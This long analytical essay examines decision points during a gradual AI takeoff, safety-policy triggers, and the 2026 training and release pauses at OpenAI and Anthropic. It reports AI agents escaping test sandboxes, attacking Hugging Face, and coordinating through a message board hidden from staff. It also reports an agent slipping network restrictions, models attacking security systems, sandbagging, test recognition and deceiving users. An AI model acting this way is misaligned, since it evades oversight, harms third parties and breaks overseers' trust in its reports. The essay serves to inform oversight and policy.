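# Decision Points in a Gradual AI Takeoff: What Can Be Done at Each, by Whom, and How Many There Are

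## What a decision point is, and why a gradual takeoff should have many

An artificial intelligence (AI) "takeoff" is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated how that period would unfold. Hanson expected decades of piecemeal invention, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected something between a few hours and a few years, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

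If one AI system arrives far more capable than any before it, its builders must have every safeguard ready beforehand, without any trial and error. If abilities rise step by step, developers and governments may be able to examine each system, act on what they find, and examine the next. A decision point is a moment when they can do this. A company might hold back or retrain a model, a parliament might pass a law, or rival developers might agree on a limit. At least two leading AI companies have built their safety plans on the expectation that such moments will keep coming. How well founded that expectation is depends partly on what "gradual" means, and people use the word in two senses.

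### Continuous progress and slow progress

One way to classify takeoffs is by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measured takeoff by economic output instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that takeoff would probably be slow, by which he meant that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and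 in one year 100%. So Christiano expects several years of growth at almost seven times today's rate before output first doubles in a single year. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any growing economy that doubled in one year would meet the definition, because that year would sit inside a four-year stretch in which output had also doubled.

A takeoff that is slow in this sense could be over in a few years, and Bostrom would have called it moderate. It also brings large effects earlier than the word "slow" may suggest, because AI starts remaking the economy well before the most powerful kind arrives.

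Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky disputes this second step. He points out that the first working atomic bomb had laboratory precursors, but none of them destroyed a tenth of a city, and that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different effects on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential, whereas AI companies push directly for usefulness and would pick up such gains as they appeared. Alexander found this reply persuasive enough to put little weight on the chimpanzee comparison. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky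 is certain, and by Alexander's account Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Continuity is a separate matter. In AI forecasting, progress is continuous when a new observation fits the trend one would have drawn from earlier data. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use a more careful version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) They assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They state that they are not assuming any limit on the speed of progress in calendar time. The inputs themselves could grow very fast, especially once AI systems do the research.

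A simple model that Shah and colleagues take from the economics of research shows how far apart the two ideas can come. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, suppose that AI does all the research on that software, and hold the stock of computers fixed. Then

dA/dt = k · A^γ

where *k* is a constant that depends on the stock of computers, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly better software speeds up the search for still better software. When γ is above 1, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before it, by a factor of 2^(1−γ). Take γ = 1.5 as an illustration. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes about eight and a half, then six, then a little over four, then three. The curve has no jump anywhere in it. Yet an organization that needs five months to react can keep up with the first three doublings and none of the later ones.

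It is unsettled whether γ exceeds 1, which happens when a ratio that economists call the returns to research is greater than 1. The best data, from computer chess, give a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the middle estimate is above 1, but not significantly so. The model is too optimistic about growth in leaving out the experiments that researchers must run on scarce computers, and too pessimistic in holding computing power fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for. They also cite a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, whose median estimate was three years from AI that can automate 20% of human mental work (weighted by economic value) to AI that can automate nearly all of it.

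Alexander has compared this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points beside it, but you still would not want to ski down. For people making decisions during a takeoff, continuity affects how much they can learn about the next system from the last one, and speed affects how long they have to use what they learned.

### Four conditions

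A new and alarming test result is not yet a decision point. Four things have to be present together:

- a signal, meaning new information about what AI systems can do or are doing;
- an available action that would make a difference;
- someone able to take that action;
- enough time for the action to take effect before it is too late to help.

The last condition compares the response time with the time until the next system or the harm arrives. The response time runs from the first signal to the moment the action takes effect.

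To see how the conditions work, suppose a company trains a series of models, each better than the last at finding flaws in software. The table describes three levels.

| Level | What the model can do | Actions that open up | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds well-known kinds of flaw in small programs when a person points it to the right file | The company can build tests and name in advance a result that will trigger a restriction; programmers can check their own code | Nothing yet |
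| 2 | Finds unknown flaws in widely used software, though an expert must still turn them into an attack | The company can measure how much the model speeds up an expert, keep the strongest version for vetted users, and train the public version to refuse; maintainers can use it to repair flaws first; legislators have a concrete example | The argument that the model is too weak to do harm |
| 3 | Finds flaws and breaks into well-defended networks with no human help | The company can withhold the model, stop training a successor, and guard the model's files as a target for thieves; governments can press for shared limits with a demonstration in hand | Repair schedules that assume attackers need weeks; tests in a loosely isolated environment |

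Holding back the level 1 model would achieve almost nothing. It would also be hard to check whether retraining had taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, because it can hardly carry them out. At level 2, both holding the model back and retraining it make sense. By level 3, a public release may no longer be an option, and some measures that would have worked well at level 2, such as giving maintainers a head start, have lost much of their value.

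Now suppose four months separate level 2 from level 3. The company can restrict access within days, so level 2 is a decision point for it. Maintainers who need six months to repair their software can finish only part of the job. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law gets a signal at level 2 but no decision point, unless it writes a law that already covers level 3. The same test result can therefore be a decision point for one group and not for another, so a claim that a takeoff will contain "many" decision points is incomplete unless it includes who would decide and what they would do.

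The case is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. He describes the present as a narrow window for using the best available models to secure critical systems, which makes it a decision point in the sense used here.

### Why an action becomes available

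Of the four conditions, having an available action is the easiest to take for granted. A developer could always decline to train a model, but other actions become possible, or worth taking, only when AI reaches a certain level, for three reasons.

A decision point sometimes arises because there is now something to measure. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Waiting until such a harm appears is too dangerous, but precautions designed before the evidence exists are more likely to be useless or counterproductive. A weaker system with a milder form of the problem eases this dilemma, because researchers can test safeguards on it.

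Pachocki gives an example from OpenAI. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check those steps for signs of bad intent. This method, called chain-of-thought monitoring, was of little use until models reasoned at length in text. Measurement can also get harder again. Pachocki says OpenAI's evaluations indicate that the company is becoming less able to rely on this monitoring, partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

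An action can also become possible because weaker AI systems can help carry it out. The people available may be unable to repair thousands of software flaws by themselves but able to do so with a level 2 model. In safety research, Shah and colleagues propose having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges, so that people can check work they could not assess alone. They consider help from AI nearly unavoidable if progress accelerates, because people working without it would have too little calendar time to notice problems and respond.

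The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is a well-known critic of relying on AI help. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), a single-author essay, objects to the hope that a powerful AI will work out how to make even more powerful AI safe. An AI capable of that might already be capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are. This is a serious objection to relying on AI for that task, but a much weaker one to narrower help, such as finding and repairing software flaws, where people can test each result themselves.

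The remaining reason is that people are now willing to act. A legislature may have had the legal power to regulate a technology for years but lacked the votes, or a company may have been able to delay a product but seen no reason to. Once they are willing, an action that was open only on paper becomes a real option, even though nothing technical has changed. Direct experience with AI can produce this willingness, as can a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe. OpenAI writes in *AI progress and recommendations* that empirical study of safety can inform decisions as large as whether the whole field should slow down.

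### The argument from gradual progress

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting many chances has four premises:

1. Similar but weaker systems come before dangerous ones.
2. The weaker systems show the failures that would matter in the dangerous ones, in a milder form.
3. Someone able to act sees those failures.
4. There is time to act on them before the more dangerous system arrives.

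If all four hold at each step of a takeoff, each step gives at least one chance to correct course, and a takeoff with more steps gives more chances.

Only the first premise is about continuity. The second is about what carries over from one system to another. In the invented case, it would hold if a level 2 model sometimes made clumsy attempts to get out of its test environment, so that the company could study and correct the behavior. It would fail if the behavior first appeared in a model skilled enough to succeed. The third is about people and institutions. Whoever holds the test results must understand them and either have the power to act or tell somebody who does. The fourth is about speed, and continuity does not guarantee that it holds.

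Alexander's summary of the gradual view brings out a tension in the third premise. On his account, a slow takeoff offers more chances to act but divides the ability to use them among many companies and states, leaving "no real locus of control". He writes that the coming change will be obvious before the situation becomes desperate, and that there will be time to test AI slightly below human level and to bring governments on board. In a sudden takeoff, one actor would hold all the power but have almost no warning.

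### Who relies on it

The best-known early statement of this argument from an AI laboratory is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023 by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman writes that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI would release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. His version of the argument relies mostly on the third and fourth premises. He expects the final stages to go quickly even if the start is slow, and he thinks developers will probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures.

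Two years later, the company made continuity the center of its case. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published around the beginning of March 2025, OpenAI says it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, so OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". That conclusion depends on the second premise, though OpenAI says elsewhere on the same page that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive for later ones.

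Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). MIRI objected to the word "continuous". On the same page where OpenAI calls progress continuous, it expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and says the result will probably differ more from today's world than today's differs from the 1500s. A process can follow its trend line exactly and still be overwhelming, so continuity alone does not make OpenAI's trial-and-error approach safe. MIRI suspects that OpenAI is using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", which the company's own forecast contradicts. MIRI's criticism of the wording is fair. It does not refute the first two premises, but it shows that OpenAI still needs a separate argument for the fourth.

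Google DeepMind's paper states its assumptions more openly. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem. They set that scenario aside because they assume approximate continuity. From this they conclude that researchers can test safety methods on each generation of models and discover which assumptions break as capabilities grow. Researchers can also plan for the abilities likely to arise over the next several increases in scale and leave more distant ones for later. Shah and colleagues accept that calendar time may be very short, so they respond to the fourth premise by using AI to speed up safety work and favoring methods that developers can apply quickly to existing systems.

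Pachocki's essay, from September 2026, is more guarded than OpenAI's earlier statements. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones, and increasingly to drive their own development. He still wants developers to proceed step by step, building up safety cases (written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for increasingly capable systems. But he no longer counts on the technology developing slowly enough to leave time for this. He calls for mandatory safety standards as a condition of continued development, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. In his version of the argument, developers and governments have to make the fourth premise true.

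## Setting the trigger before the evidence arrives

Voluntary slowdowns of the kind Pachocki hopes for depend on developers recognizing when to slow down. Developers can prepare by deciding in advance which result will count as a warning and how they will respond. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises a specific safeguard or pause if a model reaches a specific capability. The trigger is the test result or event that sets off the promised action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company safety policy of this sort in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the research institute GovAI.

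Such promises are one answer to the evidence dilemma that Shah and colleagues describe, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Although a commitment doesn't strengthen weak evidence, it lets people choose the standard of proof before a finished model is waiting for release, while it is still easy to say no. Engineers can also see which safeguard to start building.

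### From a harm to a decision

A developer starts by naming a harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European AI law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Next, the developer asks what a model would have to be able to do to cause that harm. For cyberattacks, OpenAI calls the danger level Critical, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model can find flaws unknown to the makers of many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that use them (zero-day exploits) with no human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

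The trigger's wording also has to specify whom the model helps and the baseline for measuring that help. In biology, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters in a gradual takeoff because if developers compared each model only with the one before it, every step could look too small to cross the threshold.

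Developers cannot test the harm directly, so they use substitute tests. OpenAI first runs automated tests that it can repeat cheaply, and it sets beforehand the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score helps rule out the capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, because solving practice problems is easier than attacking a real network. Specialists then try to get the model to do dangerous work, outside groups run slower and more expensive tests, and the company makes an overall judgment.

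Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying them in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because predefined tests may miss new risks and the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each in advance. Those are fair reasons, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check, since they can dispute a missed score more easily than an argument.

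The developer must also write down what it will do when the trigger is met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

Finally, somebody has to confirm the result. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the determinations, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily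 on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

Most companies have filled in these steps only partly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of the documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The documents often left unclear who had the final say. The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by copying one another.

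### How far below the danger level the alert belongs

A capability keeps growing while people test for it and prepare a response. To be ready in time, a developer needs an alert level, a score below the danger level at which the response begins. Its position depends on four quantities:

- *T*, the danger level;
- *I*, the interval between tests;
- *R*, the response time;
- *D*, the time in which the measured capability doubles.

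Suppose the capability grows exponentially at a steady rate on a scale that tests can measure. In the worst case, a model passes the alert level *A* just after one test, so nobody notices until the next one, *I* months later. The response takes another *R* months. By then the capability has grown to *A* × 2^((I+R)/D). For that to be no higher than *T*,

A = T / 2^((I+R)/D)

Suppose we measure a model's hacking ability by the longest task it can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work, and set the danger level at 32 hours. Suppose also that this length doubles every four months. A company that tests monthly and needs three months to respond could lose four months, or one doubling, so it must set its alert at half the danger level, or 16 hours. A legislature that sees results every two months and needs 18 months to pass a law could lose 20 months, or five doublings, so it must start when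 models can manage only a one-hour task, one thirty-second of the danger level. The figures in the table are illustrations, with a column for slightly faster growth.

| Who acts | Interval *I* | Response time *R* | Alert if *D* is 4 months | Alert if *D* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer restricting a model | 1 month | 3 months | T/2 | about T/2.5 |
| Maintainers repairing software | 2 months | 6 months | T/4 | about T/6 |
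| Legislature passing a law | 2 months | 18 months | T/32 | about T/102 |

Slow institutions therefore face the evidence dilemma. Few legislators would vote for strict rules when a model can do only an hour of a hacker's work, and if progress then stalled, the rules would have been unnecessary. Faster growth also hurts slow institutions most. Cutting the doubling time by a month barely changes the company's alert threshold but makes the legislature's about three times lower.

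The formula also shows why preparation helps so much. A legislature could now pass a law that takes effect only when a model reaches T/2. The response time after the alert would then fall from 18 months to however long enforcement takes, and officials would act on much better evidence. A company gets the same benefit from building secure test environments before it needs them.

Real progress is less tidy than the formula assumes. A developer that tests only finished models cannot have an interval shorter than the gap between models, so it has to test during training as well. The doubling time is an estimate, and the cautious choice is the shortest plausible one. There may also be no good scale for measuring progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text,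 but that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A capability could also jump. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up.

Anthropic tried something close to this calculation and gave it up. Its original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by gains in training efficiency). With tests repeated at every fourfold increase, a model could use up 4× of the buffer before the next round, leaving 1.5×. At ninefold growth a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an example, 1.5× lasts a little over two months. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy changelog that its tests in one domain were not built to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict one with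 confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its explicit numerical margin with informal estimates and lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. With a four-month doubling time, three extra months would lower the right alert level by a factor of about 1.7, so the longer interval called for a larger margin. Anthropic judged the danger minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it noted that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

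### The "cannot rule out" standard

A developer's decision after a test result depends on where the burden of proof lies. It could restrict a model only after proving that the model has crossed a threshold, or it could restrict the model unless it can show that the threshold is still out of reach. OpenAI has used the stricter rule in some cases, treating a model as over the threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule the capability out. Restricting a safe model delays a product, while clearing a dangerous one may do damage that nobody can undo.

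OpenAI's use of its cybersecurity capability levels in 2026 is the clearest case so far of setting a trigger in advance. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. On August 7, after several days of internal tests on its upcoming model Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself). On September 1, about seven months after the first High model, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

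OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In a well-defended operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control. At the time of each announcement, outsiders had mainly the company's word for what its tests had found. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed OpenAI's account.

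The stricter rule led OpenAI to treat Astra as dangerous for 25 days before it had confirmed the danger. This helped, but it came late. Unless training in those weeks raised Astra to the Critical level, the model was already there on August 7, and OpenAI learned this only after building it. On August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new security requirements.

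The alert was set at the danger level instead of below it. The High designation in February had given about six months' notice, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at High only before release. Much of the work on securing the company's research systems began in the summer.

OpenAI also applies the "cannot rule out" rule to individual security alarms. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff from the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is easy to follow at this scale because a false alarm does little harm.

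The standard becomes more burdensome as models improve, because developers can rule out fewer thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. When a safeguard is easy enough to adopt, a developer can do so without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

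A trigger can also rest on a forecast. Anthropic counts its AI research threshold as met if it either observes or expects a dramatic acceleration of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, in a filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. One day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was based on future models. Of the triggers described here, Anthropic's comes closest to firing before the model it concerns arrives.

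### Why triggers fail to fire

Once a model has solved a test completely, the test cannot show whether the next model is more capable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, which would inflate its score. It built a new set of tasks from 20 more recent flaws, and while solving them Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A developer can keep unpublished tasks in reserve and test models on real, well-defended software, which has no top score. Both take time to prepare, and if the developer starts only after a model has reached the top score on a test, that time adds to the interval in the alert formula.

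Weak testing causes the opposite error. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such tests can place a model below the alert level when a determined user could get better performance from it. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

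Some failures appear only in long use. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something seriously wrong in any hour of work. An eight-hour test has less than a 1% chance of catching this, but over 500 hours the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Some failures may also depend on what has built up over a long task, and short tests would never reveal these, however many were run. Developers can test for as long as people will use the system, release it to a few users first, and treat an alarm raised in real use as a trigger. OpenAI's monitors examine whole sequences of activity to catch such failures.

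A trigger tied to capability can also miss harm that comes from behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which it had classed only as High.

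Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, weakens both kinds of evidence. In a test of ability, a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and stay under the alert level. In a test of behavior, it could act well only because it suspects that someone is watching. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will then show misbehavior in 1% of cases, or in none if the model recognizes every test.

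Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognized that it was being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gave a model a very hard or impossible task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The published figures do not show whether Astra had learned restraint or recognized the test. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own risk assessment is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

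For tests of ability, part of the answer is again to treat scores as lower bounds. For tests of behavior, developers need evidence from ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. They can also read a model's written reasoning, though Pachocki has warned that this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic's research threshold can also help because it depends partly on the pace of progress across many models. It is harder for a model to disguise how fast a whole company's research is moving than to fail a test on purpose, but evidence of that pace usually arrives late.

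A company can also rewrite a threshold as its models come near it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if competitors do not. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

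Critics call this a retreat. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of them, Nathan Calvin, lists the abandonment of unilateral promises to slow or stop among his objections to the company. GovAI gives a qualified defense, on balance preferring honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That defense has force, but accepting it means conceding that the earlier promise was weakest when people would most need it.

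The definition of the research threshold changed too. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress means doubling the growth in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic argues that there may then be no reason to expect further acceleration. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet on at least one earlier reading, but Anthropic declared it met four months after the second change. The action attached to the threshold had changed more than its definition.

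OpenAI's case suggests the opposite. Eleven days after the Astra finding, it announced that it would revise its framework, a sequence also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI kept the same definition of Critical when it applied the label in September, and the changes it had described by then added requirements.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that observers cannot judge such changes without a log of what changed and why. Anthropic publishes one, which is why its rewording is easy to trace. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations and regulators who could block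 training or release. Such a regulator would take the decision away from the company whose product is at stake. Until one exists, a developer could report each new model's result under both the old and new wording, so that anyone could see when a model had crossed only the old threshold.

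## Holding back a release or pausing training

When a trigger goes off, or an accident happens without one, a developer's quickest response is to stop training, using or releasing a model until it has better safeguards. News reports call almost any such step a pause, but the steps differ widely because companies build and release a model in stages and can stop at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company's own staff usually use the model next, and customers get it last. Stopping an early stage tends to be more disruptive than stopping a late one, because everything that depends on it has to wait.

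### Five things a company can stop

The least disruptive step is to keep a finished model off the market, because older models stay on sale and the company can go on using the new one and training its successor. This prevents customers from misusing the model and protects them if it behaves badly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A hold on release does little against theft or accidents inside the company. In April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorized group gained access to it the same day. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a hold on release would not have stopped them.

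A company can also release a model but limit its riskiest abilities to a few users. When OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. This compromise is attractive because the company can still sell everything else. But the model still has the restricted abilities, so the restriction is only as good as the filters and the vetting of partners. OpenAI has since relied on such measures for a model with a longer list of risks, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. That model has a Critical rating in cybersecurity and a High rating in biology and chemistry. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is also the company's first public system with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.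 OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

Stopping internal use of a model protects the company's own systems and anything its agents can reach from them. It also prevents researchers from using the model to build the next one. OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During a limited internal trial, staff had seen unwanted behavior that the company's usual tests missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Work with other models could continue throughout. This kind of pause delays research more as companies hand more of it to their own models.

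A pause in RL training stops a model from gaining new skills and removes a danger in the training itself. Models have to run code and use tools to learn to work as agents, so they can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release them. Pretraining, smaller experiments and sales can continue. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that research in other areas and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's pause in the summer.

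Delaying pretraining is the strongest of these measures, because nobody can steal, misuse or lose control of a model that does not exist yet. It also delays every product the company would have built on that model. Customers may not notice for months, since the company can keep improving and selling models it has already pretrained. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, but according to Tech Trenches it still released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

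This ranking applies to pauses of equal length. Amodei said that holding Mythos back for four months probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months, so a long hold on release can reduce a developer's lead more than a short break in training.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic used every one of these options during 2026. The table lists their main pauses in order.

| When | What the company stopped | Why | How long | Condition for resuming |
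|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public | About four months | Tech Trenches mentions none |
| From late July | OpenAI: research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | Varied by job | OpenAI had to judge each job safe |
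| Late July to August | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The attack, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Still on hold on August 18, restarted ten days later | Evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and models behaved well |
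| From August 7 | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Test results | Varied by job | Each job had to meet the requirements |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: one training run, then all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Proof that the gap was closed, and further simulated attacks |
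| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model misled users and overstepped its authority more often than earlier ones | OpenAI never released it; GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later | Further training and stronger safeguards |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard for safety and security, with no incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress |

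OpenAI first paused training because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Thousands of its agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Forlini adds that the agents broke into four other services. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months and leaving one another messages on a board that employees did not know about. On July 20, OpenAI discovered the attack and moved to shut it down.

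OpenAI used the two-week pause that followed to isolate its research systems more strictly and to extend monitoring beyond the jobs it had considered riskiest. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. These are modest sums for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its research probably cost more.

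On September 20 another agent escaped containment. OpenAI was training it to search for information using only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It also abandoned training of the model involved, as *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports.

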